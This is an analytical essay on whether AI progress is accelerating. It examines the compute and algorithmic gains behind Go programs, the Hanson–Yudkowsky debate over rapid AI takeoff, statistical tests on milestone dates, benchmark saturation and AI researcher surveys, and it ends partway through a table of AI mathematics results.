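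KataGo then surpassed ELF OpenGo with far less computing power. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs of the type ELF OpenGo used. That comes to 1.4 GPU-years, about one-fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's 74. In three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games.

Wu tested where the savings came from by removing one technique at a time and measuring how much longer training took:

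- Predicting the final score and who would own each point on the board cut training time by a factor of 1.65. A program that learns only who won has to guess which part of the board decided the game.
- Layers that combine information from the whole board gave a factor of 1.60.
- Features and shortcuts specific to Go gave 1.55.
- Searching deeply on only a quarter of the moves gave 1.37. The program finished more games this way, and so had more results to learn from.
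- Two smaller changes, one to how the program explored unusual moves and one that made it predict the opponent's reply, gave 1.25 and 1.30.

These factors multiply to about 9, which is less than the 50-fold saving. Wu suspects that the product is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short test runs ended. Differences in engineering probably explain some of the remaining gap, so not all of the saving is progress in methods.

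*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied the same approach to other tasks. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. For Go, they estimate that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's strength with eight times less compute, because its whole training run used 4.4 times less and it caught up after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps.

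This estimate for Go is probably much too high, because it seems to mix AlphaGo Zero's two runs. AlphaZero caught up with the 3-day version, which it also beat by 60 games to 40 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). But the factor of 4.4 fits the compute used in the 40-day run. The training details in Tian and colleagues imply that AlphaZero played about 21 million games with 800 simulations per move. By that count, the 40-day run used about 5.5 times as much compute as AlphaZero, and the 3-day run used about half as much as AlphaZero. AlphaZero would then have needed slightly more compute than the 3-day version to reach the same strength.

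AlphaZero's training procedure used hardware more efficiently than AlphaGo Zero's. In AlphaGo Zero's training, machines had to wait while each new network was tested against the old one, and AlphaZero dropped this test. When Tian and colleagues trained small networks both ways for 12 hours, the one trained with AlphaZero's procedure won all 100 games against the other.

These comparisons start only once a program has reached the level in question, so they miss whatever first made that level possible. Hernandez and Brown guess that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* describes a two-stage pattern in which a new capability at first takes a great deal of compute, and refined versions then need much less. The Go programs fit this pattern. After 2017, methods could improve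 quickly without the improvement showing up in a list of first victories.

### How Elo rises with compute

Experiments on smaller games show how much playing strength extra compute adds when the method stays the same. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The networks varied in size and training time, and the boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. In the range between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points on every board size.

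Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same kind of relationship in Connect Four and Pentago, but with a gentler slope. They express it as a power law. If C₁ and C₂ are two amounts of training compute, then

gain in Elo = 400 × α × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

where α depends on the game and the type of network. Connect Four and Pentago both gave α = 0.55, or 220 points for every tenfold increase. Jones's results for Hex correspond to an α of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggest that it comes from the games themselves or the design of the networks.

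Because the formula is logarithmic, a steady gain in Elo takes exponential growth in compute. If compute doubles every 3.4 months, the formula gives about 230 points a year at the Connect Four rate and 530 at Jones's rate for Hex. If the doubling time lengthens to 8.7 months, the gains fall to about 90 and 210 points a year, even though compute is still growing exponentially. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that a regularity like this lets researchers plan how much compute they need for a given strength.

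Training compute can also replace compute during play. On the largest Hex board, Jones found that a program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about 15 times less search per move. If Go followed the same rule, about eight times as much training compute would have made up for the cut from 48 TPUs to four. So a program that runs on fewer chips may have had more training rather than a more efficient method.

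These slopes may not hold for Go, which is far more complex than any of the three games. Neumann and Gros also found that the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much smaller than the best size their trend predicts for the compute used. If the trend holds for Go, DeepMind could have built a stronger program with the same compute by training a larger network for less time.

### Dividing up the gains

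| Step | Gain in Elo | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Fan | 1,211 | About 940 points depended on extra playing hardware |
| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee | 595 | No reliable division |
| AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master | 1,119 | Better network design could explain nearly all of it |
| AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero | 327 | More training compute could explain all of it, but so could better methods |

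The 940 points in the first row are the difference between AlphaGo's lead with its full hardware and its lead with one GPU, not the contribution of hardware alone.

To produce AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind changed the networks, their training and the chips within five months. Hernandez and Brown wanted to include AlphaGo Lee in their efficiency estimates but did not have enough information.

The evidence that better methods drove the gain is strongest for AlphaGo Master. The new network design added about 1,200 points in DeepMind's comparison, and Master played on fewer chips than its predecessor. Master may also have had much more training compute, so the new design may not explain the whole gain. But better methods probably account for most of Master's gain over its predecessor, which makes up 55% of the 2,041 points between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero.

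AlphaGo Zero's lead over Master, 327 Elo points, is small enough that more compute alone could explain it. At the rates for Hex and Connect Four, a gain of that size takes about 5 to 30 times as much training compute. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used 12 times as much compute as its 3-day run, but how it compares with Master's training is unknown.

We can't assign effort a separate share of AlphaGo's gain. DeepMind's larger team presumably found better methods sooner and made better use of its hardware, so the gains from methods and hardware already include the team's contribution. To isolate it, we would need to know how long one or two people would have taken to make the same progress with DeepMind's computers.

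## What did Yudkowsky and Hanson conclude from AlphaGo Zero?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, concluded that AlphaGo Zero supported his view that a single AI project could gain capability very fast and leave everyone else behind. The economist Robin Hanson replied that one Go program provided little evidence either way. They disagreed about how suddenly capability can rise and how widely the gains spread, so even if Yudkowsky was right, that would not show that AI progress was accelerating.

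The two had debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges. Yudkowsky expected what he called "FOOM", in which an AI improves its own design, gets better at improving it, and within weeks or even hours becomes far smarter than anything else around. Hanson expected a gradual change across the whole economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* likens Hanson's view to the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention gave people a starting point for the next.

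### Yudkowsky's argument

Hanson had stressed that an AI, like people, would need the knowledge that humans build up over generations. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and then played better than any earlier version. But dropping the human games may not have made it stronger, since extra training compute could explain its small lead over AlphaGo Master. Go also suits self-play unusually well, because the rules are fixed and every game has a clear winner. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and answered that humans had the same rules and still needed centuries to learn the game.

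If AI systems no longer need human examples, that removes one possible limit on progress. Whether progress then accelerates depends on what the next limit is.

Yudkowsky also took AlphaGo Zero's simpler design as a sign that architecture, the overall design of a system, can matter more than a large collection of specialised parts. DeepMind's changes to the network produced large gains, which gives him some support, but a single redesign produces a one-time gain. Redesigns would accelerate progress only if they came more often or brought larger gains each time.

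On Hanson's view, one laboratory shouldn't get far ahead, because it relies on components that many other companies develop. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. But DeepMind's lead doesn't by itself show that its progress sped up, because its competitors may have barely started. The lead was also fairly short, since Facebook's ELF OpenGo was superhuman by 2019.

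Yudkowsky's remaining point was that Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far beyond human strength in about two years, without any self-improvement by the AI. This comparison ignores the programs' earlier progress in handicap games. Go programs did improve faster once AlphaGo arrived, but that is one increase in the rate of progress, in one game. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains", which shows only that he had expected slower progress.

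### Hanson's reply

Hanson had already answered a similar claim in 2016, after Yudkowsky wrote that progress in Go confirmed his own side of the debate. Hanson argued that a firm can transform a product with one secret invention, but no single invention changes a nation's economy much because the economy combines the work of so many firms. He thought a Go program was like a product, while an AI that could do almost all the mental work in an economy would be more like a nation. He therefore expected many teams to build such an AI out of many small gains, with no team very far ahead.

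He also said that he would change his mind if he saw a dataset of software projects and innovations in which some kinds of AI software showed unusually large and general gains. With such data, one could estimate the chance that a single small team would end up with most of the power of advanced AI. One success like AlphaGo isn't enough to estimate this, because nobody knows how many other projects to count alongside it.

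In October 2017 Hanson also argued that the success of AlphaGo Zero, which was built mainly on one simple tool, is weak evidence about how complex a broadly capable system has to be. Computer science has long had simple, general methods that outperform people at narrow tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he considered AlphaGo Zero's method a valuable addition to them. But programmers solve most problems by combining many such tools, and they spend much of their effort managing the resulting complexity. Hanson thought the broadest systems we have, such as the human brain, would provide better evidence.

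Some readers thought Hanson dismissed the evidence too completely. One pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had improved by removing the complicated, specialised components that earlier game programs had needed, and argued that this should count as some evidence even if Go is a narrow task.

Hanson's picture of many small gains is compatible with acceleration. If researchers start making small improvements more often, progress speeds up without any visible jump. Large breakthroughs can also keep arriving at the same average rate for decades, without acceleration.

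He came closest to addressing whether the rate is rising when he compared big new tools to terrorist attacks. A big attack is weak evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, and each quiet day is weak evidence that they aren't. Suppose big new tools arrive at random, and we can't tell whether they average one every ten years or one every five. A year with a new tool almost doubles the odds of the faster rate, while each year without one lowers those odds by about 10%, so seven quiet years beforehand would roughly cancel out the effect of the new tool.

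Hanson's own forecast was much less cautious. He wrote that AI progress, averaged over all domains, had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. This forecast assumes that the past rates were measured correctly and would continue, and progress in language models has since made it look far too slow.

One reader asked what evidence would change people's minds. A commenter who leaned towards Hanson named two things:

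- a scientific consensus that the human brain is fairly simple and uniform
- long-run data in which AI systems become more capable without becoming more complex.

The commenter wrote that AlphaGo Zero might be part of such a trend, but that a single data point was weak evidence. Another reader counted it as the third or fourth point, after neural networks' successes in image recognition and Atari games. That reader added that the run of successes might instead have occurred because the technology had only just become usable and researchers were trying the simplest applications first. In that case, progress would slow once those ran out. Distinguishing the two explanations would take years of further data.

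### A break in the trend or a neglected field?

In 2021 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long written discussion with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also expected gradual change. Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo should have surprised people who held such views. Christiano thought AlphaGo was roughly what one should expect when a large laboratory enters a field that had depended on individual programmers. Go had attracted very little investment, so many easy improvements remained. He predicted that jumps would become rarer as more money flowed into AI, because competitors would already have found the easy gains.

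Christiano acknowledged that AlphaGo was a large advance. He put AlphaZero about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At an earlier rate of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of schedule. Adjusting for extra hardware and the bias in self-play ratings lowered his estimate to between seven and nine years, though his overall best guess was still about ten. This is roughly double the lead of the first AlphaGo, because it counts the whole series of programs as one advance.

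Yudkowsky distrusted such calculations. He argued that, with hindsight, someone can nearly always find a measure on which events look smooth. This is a good reason to choose the measure in advance, but Christiano fairly replied that the estimate of one stone a year for Go was in print before AlphaGo existed.

Yudkowsky's stronger objection was that important advances often come from areas where few people have invested. Many companies were spending heavily on better software in general, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's hardware was trying to build something like AlphaGo. The same could happen again, so heavy spending on AI as a whole would not rule out another jump.

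EfficientZero, a new program, provided a test case in November 2021. It had learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, whereas DeepMind's MuZero had used 200 million. Yudkowsky at first thought that this result, if true, refuted Christiano's view. But MuZero had apparently also reached higher scores, and an outside estimate put the real improvement in efficiency at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the two previous steps, each about a year apart, had been fourfold and twofold. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary for software and conceded the point. These figures were rough guesses, but they show how an apparent break in a trend can disappear when the systems are compared on equal terms.

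Christiano, the gradualist, was the one who predicted acceleration. He expected AI to double the speed of AI research at some point, then double it again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. In 2018 he had proposed that change would count as gradual if world output doubled over a full four years before it first doubled within a single year. Such growth is smooth, but its doubling time keeps getting shorter. Yudkowsky expected the world economy to grow at about its usual pace until a sudden end. AlphaGo can't settle this disagreement because it did not speed up the research that produced it.

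When Christiano asked about the rate of AI progress, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure it and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. He had only a rough feeling that progress had been faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020. That would mean progress slowed after AlphaGo Zero, whose speed he had emphasized more than anyone else.

### What language models have borne out

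Language models have supported Yudkowsky's point about the simplicity of the design. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's post about three years later that much of it also applied to OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They used a simple, standard neural network and a lot of compute, and they beat many specialised programs without being trained for the specific task. GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 mainly because it was bigger. A year later, Kokotajlo estimated that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of everyone else.

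Yudkowsky later said that reality had gone further in his direction than he had argued in 2008. Systems that could do many different things had needed surprisingly little architectural complexity and had improved surprisingly fast with more compute. But he also concluded that if capability could rise quickly without self-improvement, AI might spend some time at impressive levels before any FOOM began, which weakened part of his original case.

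*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, compared the two men's predictions with later events. It drew the predictions from the text of their collected debate, to avoid picking only the famous ones, and assessed whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question in the debate | Whose view the review favours |
|---|---|
| Would a huge database of facts entered by hand be a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
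| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who thought so |
| Would AI systems easily share what they learn, and would improvements spread between projects? | Hanson, who thought so |
| Would better algorithms matter much more than compute? | Hanson, who put more weight on hardware |
| Would AI need the knowledge that humans have accumulated? | Unclear, leaning towards Hanson |
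| Would progress come from a few big insights or many small ones? | Hanson, who expected many small ones |

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts Hanson slightly ahead, but the result depends on how much weight each question gets. It also finds no place in the debate where Yudkowsky clearly predicted that simple designs would work across many domains, although he later took credit for predicting it. The evidence on simplicity therefore supports his general outlook more than his forecasting record.

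AlphaGo Zero could not settle the question about human knowledge by itself. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II had to start from human games, and language models learned from a large share of everything people have written. But the review came out before the first reasoning models, which learn partly by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. That method is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned, so Yudkowsky's position looks better now than it did in 2023.

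Compute bears most directly on the rate of progress. Yudkowsky had guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. If so, one new idea might have raised capability enormously overnight. In practice, researchers needed vastly more hardware as well as better methods, so the rate of progress has depended partly on spending, as it did in Go.

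## Can the dates of milestones show acceleration?

The dates of milestones are weak evidence of acceleration. Famous wins by game programs came closer together in the years before 2018, but a constant rate of progress could have produced similar dates. Small changes to the list of milestones also change the result. The time AI systems take to master a new benchmark is a better measure, though it has biases of its own.

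Hanson's point was that one big event tells us little about how often big events happen. A list of them might tell us more. If notable events follow each other at shorter and shorter intervals, the argument goes, progress must be speeding up. Eight milestones in games between 1990 and the end of 2017 seem to fit:

| Program | Milestone | Date | Years since start of 1990 | Months since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
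| Chinook | Took the checkers title for humans and machines | August 1994 | 4.6 | |
| Deep Blue | Beat the world chess champion | May 1997 | 7.4 | 33 |
| Logistello | Beat the world Othello champion | August 1997 | 7.6 | 3 |
| Watson | Beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! | February 2011 | 21.1 | 162 |
| DeepMind's Atari program | Learned dozens of video games from the screen | February 2015 | 25.2 | 48 |
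| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol at Go | March 2016 | 26.2 | 13 |
| Libratus | Beat four professionals at two-player poker | January 2017 | 27.1 | 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | October 2017 | 27.8 | 9 |

The last four gaps between milestones shrink from 48 months to nine. But the shortest gap was in 1997, and the longest came right after it.

### What the argument assumes

Suppose two milestones lie a distance D apart on some scale of capability, and AI systems move along that scale at a rate r. Then

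gap = D / r

The time between milestones halves if the rate of progress, r, doubles, but it also halves if the next milestone is only half as far away. So shorter gaps show acceleration only if a fixed rule determines what counts as a milestone and the steps between milestones are about equally hard.

The eight games meet neither condition. Chinook took its title after the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness, while Deep Blue won its match by defeating its opponent in play. The Atari program outperformed professional game testers on only 47% of its games, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). If that result counts as a milestone, so should TD-Gammon, an IBM program that learned backgammon through self-play and was playing almost as well as the best humans by 1992. The steps also differ greatly in size. Go programs took about 30 years to progress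 through the range of human ability, and the win over Lee Sedol came near the end of that period, whereas AlphaGo Zero improved on a program that was already beating every professional it played.

The events should also be independent, so that each one is a separate piece of evidence. But DeepMind produced three of the last four, all by combining deep learning with learning from trial and error, and one advance in method can produce several milestones close together.

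Finally, the dates can show acceleration only if effort stays constant. Ten teams that each need ten years to reach a milestone will produce about one a year. Twenty such teams will produce about two a year, although no team is working any faster. In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much less progress the field would have made over the previous decade with fewer resources. The median answers were 30% less with half the research effort and 40% less with half the funding. These are guesses, but they imply that growth in the field is enough to make milestones more frequent.

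### The Laplace test

Even if we accept the list, we need to know how often a constant rate would produce dates like these by chance. The Laplace test, which engineers use to check whether a machine is breaking down more and more often, is a simple way to find out. If events happen at a constant average rate over a period of length T, each one is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period. The average date of n events should then be close to the midpoint, T/2, with a standard deviation of T × √(1/(12n)). The test measures how many standard deviations the actual average lies from the midpoint:

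U = (mean event time − T/2) / (T × √(1/(12n)))

A positive U means the events bunch towards the end of the period. By convention, a value above about 2 is good evidence of a trend.

For the eight games, T is 28 years and the mean event time is 18.4 years, compared with a midpoint of 14. The denominator is 28 × √(1/96), or 2.86, so U is about 1.5. A constant rate would give a value at least this high about 6% of the time. This figure overstates the evidence for acceleration, because people started asking whether AI was accelerating just after a striking event. When a period ends on an event, events tend to look clustered near its end.

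AlphaGo Zero is also the second entry for Go. Without it, the mean event time is 17.0 years and U is about 1.0, which a constant rate would match or exceed about 16% of the time. Other reasonable choices move the result further:

| List and period | U |
|---|---|
| All eight games, 1990 to 2017 | 1.5 |
| Without AlphaGo Zero | 1.0 |
| All eight games plus TD-Gammon | 1.0 |
| First four games only, 1990 to 2014 | −0.6 |
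| All eight games, 1980 to 2017 | 2.4 |
| Eight games plus three from 2019, 1990 to 2019 | 2.5 |
| The same eleven without AlphaGo Zero and Pluribus | 1.7 |

At the end of 2014, the test would have shown a faint sign that milestones were becoming rarer. The two values above 2 are not much more reliable than the others. Starting in 1980 assumes that no game program from the 1980s belongs on the list. The three additions from 2019 are OpenAI Five in the video game Dota 2, AlphaStar in StarCraft II, and Pluribus in six-player poker. If repeats of Go and poker don't count, U drops back below 2.

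A low U isn't good evidence of a constant rate either, because with only eight events the test would usually miss even a doubling. If the true rate of milestones had doubled halfway through the 28 years, U would average only about 0.8.

### Kurzweil's charts and recency bias

A much longer list would solve the problem of having too few milestones, but only if its compiler knew as much about the distant past as about the recent past. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* plots milestones from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil took as evidence that evolution and technology have been accelerating throughout.

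Remembering recent events in more detail than older ones would produce the same line. If someone lists one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from ten, the gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is 90% of the age of the earlier event, so the points lie exactly on a straight line. Someone who remembered events this way in 1500 would have drawn the same line, with progress appearing to accelerate up to 1500.

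Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) pointed out that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. Extending the line to the month before the article implied that inventions as important as the telephone or the computer should be arriving about a week apart. They obviously weren't, so the trend did not continue into the years when readers could check it.

Kurzweil also charted lists by other people, including the physicist Theodore Modis, which should have reduced the effect of his own choices. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) recalls that ten years earlier he believed the discovery was his own, and that he then kept his distance from a growing following that he found unscientific. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* reports that Modis built his list of "canonical milestones" by combining twelve respected sources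 with his own. Combining lists reduces the effect of quirks in any one of them, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share.

The way Modis combined them could even add to the bias. Each date is generally an average over a cluster of events, as Modis explains in an appendix to a later book chapter. A cluster probably covers more time in earlier periods. Prehistoric events a million years apart can be grouped into one milestone, while modern events a few decades apart count separately. The gaps between milestones would then shrink towards the present partly because the clusters cover less time.

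Modis eventually rejected Kurzweil's conclusion, arguing in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that natural growth which looks exponential always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which levels off. The two curves are hard to tell apart at first. On the logistic, the usual S-curve, growth that has reached 10% of its final level is only 10% below the exponential it seemed to be following. It can still grow about tenfold from there, and Modis estimates that growth by a similar factor remains from the point where Kurzweil expected the curve to shoot upwards.

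Modis fitted an S-curve to his milestones and put the period of fastest change at around 1990. If the curve is right, important events should have become rarer since then. That date is no more reliable than Kurzweil's forecast, because it comes from the same sort of list. The same milestones can support either endless acceleration or a slowdown that began around 1990, depending on the curve fitted to them.

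Accelerating trends can break down even when the data are good. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships grew along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. About a decade earlier, the civilian steamship *Great Eastern* appeared, about five times as heavy as any ship before it. It lost money, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

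### How quickly AI systems master new benchmarks

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because their release dates and scores are on record. The question is then how long after a benchmark's release AI systems match human scores or saturate the benchmark, meaning that they score too high for it to separate better systems from worse ones. *Dynabench* (2021) reports that AI systems used to take decades to match estimates of human performance, but take only a few years on newer datasets. For example, the ImageNet contest in image recognition began in 2010, and programs passed an estimate of human accuracy in 2015. GLUE, a set of language tasks, came out in 2018, and programs passed its human baseline in 2019.

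The pattern extends beyond a few famous cases. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers data on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. A large share of them quickly approached saturation. But many never came into wide use, and scores tended to rise in unforeseen bursts, so one benchmark's history is a poor guide to the pace of the whole field.

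Scores on recent benchmarks have also risen quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects, the best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a single year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI had released this version of the test only in August 2024. The rise doesn't show whether progress was faster than the year before, and the benchmark can't measure what happened next because scores have almost no room left to improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists evaluation methods among the things that are struggling to keep up with AI.

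Old and new benchmarks are hard to compare mainly because they start at different levels of capability. People usually design a benchmark so that the best current systems do badly but still score above zero, since a test on which every system scores zero is of little use. As AI improves, new benchmarks therefore start at a higher level. The distance D in the formula gap = D / r then differs between benchmarks, and a short time to human level may only mean that the first systems were already close to it.

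The chart in *Dynabench* doesn't show how far below people programs started on each benchmark. It sets each benchmark's first score to −1 and the human score to 0, so a small initial gap looks the same as a large one.

Benchmark designers have also been trying to make their tests harder, which should lengthen the time to saturation. If AI systems saturate the harder new tests as quickly as they did the older ones, that is some evidence of faster progress. But to use this evidence, we would need to measure how much harder the new tests are, which we can't do from release dates.

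Benchmarks also attract more effort than they used to. In the 1990s, a benchmark might have attracted a handful of university groups, while large companies now compete on popular tests and report their scores with every new model. These models are general-purpose, so a single release can set records on many benchmarks at once. Ten benchmarks that saturate in the same year may reflect only one or two advances.

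Another bias comes from looking only at benchmarks that AI systems have already mastered. Suppose that, of the benchmarks introduced in each period, a quarter take one year to master, a quarter take five, a quarter ten and a quarter twenty. A researcher who counts only the benchmarks mastered by 2021 would include all those from 1998, which took nine years on average. From 2014, the researcher would include only those that took one or five years, for an average of three. From 2018, only those that took one year would count. The average falls from nine years to one although progress has not sped up. To avoid this bias, the researcher has to include the unmastered benchmarks and record how long each has gone unmastered so far.

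A list of only the subjects where AI did well would leave out unsolved tasks such as reading analogue clocks. The Decoder reports that a top model in the AI Index reads them correctly only 50.1% of the time, even though AI models beat human baselines on doctoral-level science questions.

The date of success also depends on the pass mark. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Toby Ord's analysis of METR's time horizons, which found that the horizon is about four times shorter when models must succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time. If the horizon doubles every seven months, models would reach a given task length 14 months later under the stricter standard. The rate of progress would be the same under either standard, but a list of milestones that mixed the two could show a speed-up or slowdown that never happened.

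*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also observes that AI systems that pass an expert baseline do so quickly and don't fall back below it. But the human baseline is fixed, so a quick crossing shows only that progress is fast compared with the range of human ability.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts instead started with measured trends in technology and looked for the events that broke them. The study covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives, book production and chess ratings. The researchers chose areas where they expected to find jumps, so the rate of jumps they found is more like an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general.

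Of the 38 trends, 20 contained at least one jump worth ten or more years of earlier progress, and 15 contained one worth a century or more. Many of these jumps appeared in short or noisy series, where an ordinary fluctuation can look like a jump. Only ten events produced a jump of at least a century that clearly stood out from the earlier trend. They included the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons.

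None of the jumps were in AI. From 1984 to 2018, the rating of the best chess program was never more than ten years ahead of its trend, and the largest departure Grace noticed was about four years, in 2008. That period includes Deep Blue's win over the world champion. AlexNet, often described as the start of modern deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend is based on just two years of earlier competitions.

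Famous inventions did not reliably produce jumps. AI Impacts found no jump in US syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, because the death rate was already falling fast. The printing press had a clearer effect on the growth rate of book production than on its level. The number of books produced in Western Europe doubled about every 104 years before the press and about every 43 years after it. On average, large and clear jumps accounted for only 14% of the total progress in a trend, so a list of dramatic events would miss most of it.

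A record can also jump while the technology behind it improves smoothly. For decades, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes were getting steadily faster, but they didn't affect the record until 1919, when one could fly far enough to make the crossing, at about four times the speed of the best liners. Similarly, a victory over a human champion marks the day when gradual improvement passed a threshold.

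Jumps may mark the start of a period of faster progress. Grace counted 20 trends with jumps and 15 whose rate of progress changed sharply. In 14 trends, or 70% of those with jumps, at least one jump coincided with a sharp change in rate. Grace described this as a quick observation that needed checking. Part of the link may come from the method, because when a trend bends upwards between two widely spaced measurements, the first point after the bend looks like a jump. Still, the link suggests that a faster trend is a serious possibility after a clear jump.

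The study also gives a small test of whether big advances are becoming more frequent across technology. Grace saw no obvious increase since 1800. Of the nine events since 1900 that produced clear jumps of at least ten years, seven happened by 1960, halfway through the period. If the rate had been constant, seven or more would fall in the first half about 9% of the time. By the reasoning of the milestone argument, this is a hint that technological progress slowed down, nearly as strong as the hint of acceleration from the eight games.

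### What AI researchers perceived

AI researchers can compare the pace of progress at two different times without agreeing on a list of milestones. The 2016 survey asked them which area of AI they had worked in longest, and then in which half of their time there the rate of progress had been higher. They could also answer that the two halves were about the same. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, concluded from the answers that researchers believed machine learning had accelerated. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare them with the results of two later surveys:

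| Year of survey | Respondents in the whole survey | Faster in second half | Faster in first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 738 | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 60% | 17% |

In each survey, researchers who reported a speed-up outnumbered those who reported a slowdown by at least three to one. The 2016 respondents answered in May and June, soon after the Lee Sedol match but more than a year before AlphaGo Zero.

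These answers cover short periods. The median career was six years in 2016, so a typical respondent compared roughly 2010 to 2013 with 2013 to 2016. In the 2023 survey, respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years, according to the 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. They mostly compared the years around 2020 with the two and a half years before October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

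Several biases would lead respondents to report a speed-up. Recent advances are easier to remember, and researchers may not notice how much is changing when they first enter a field. The surveys also invited only people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. If researchers leave areas that stall, fewer of those who saw a slowdown would be invited. To correct for these biases, we would need to know how people answer the same question in a field where progress has been steady.

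The percentages also measure how many researchers thought progress had sped up, not by how much. The result would be 100% if every researcher thought progress had become 5% faster, but lower if two-thirds thought it had become three times as fast. So the fall from 67% in 2016 to 56% in 2022 means that a smaller share of respondents thought progress was speeding up, not that progress slowed.

The researchers' forecasts don't clearly assume a speed-up either. In the 2023 survey, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. At a constant rate of progress, the remaining distance would take a median of 19 more years. Respondents gave machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people an even chance of existing within 24 years. The second target is harder because it covers all tasks rather than one area,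 but people who expected rapid acceleration might still have given an earlier date.

The forecast date has since moved closer. In 2016, the combined forecast gave an even chance of such machines by 2061. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The latest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026 with answers from December 2024 and put the date at 2042, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports.

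A forecast date that moves 13 years closer within about a year shows that researchers changed their minds, perhaps because progress had been faster than they expected. As with the Go forecasts before AlphaGo, progress can beat expectations without accelerating if researchers had underestimated the earlier rate. Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less between 2022 and 2023. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date came forward by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Many of those tasks were already expected in less than ten years, which left less room for a large shift, but the difference still suggests that researchers revised their general outlook more than their view of what AI would be able to do next.

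## Do the AI results in mathematics of 2024 to 2026 show acceleration?

AI results in mathematics since 2024 show an enormous rise in ability, and they suggest that the rate of progress also rose during 2026. They can't show by how much, because nobody can measure the difficulty of open problems on a single scale, and because some of the clustering of results in late 2026 has causes other than faster progress.

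| Date | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | DeepMind's systems solved four of six very hard problems for school students |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | An OpenAI language model solved five of six within the contest's time limits |
| January 2026 | Erdős problem 728 solved | GPT-5.2 Pro answered an open research question largely on its own |
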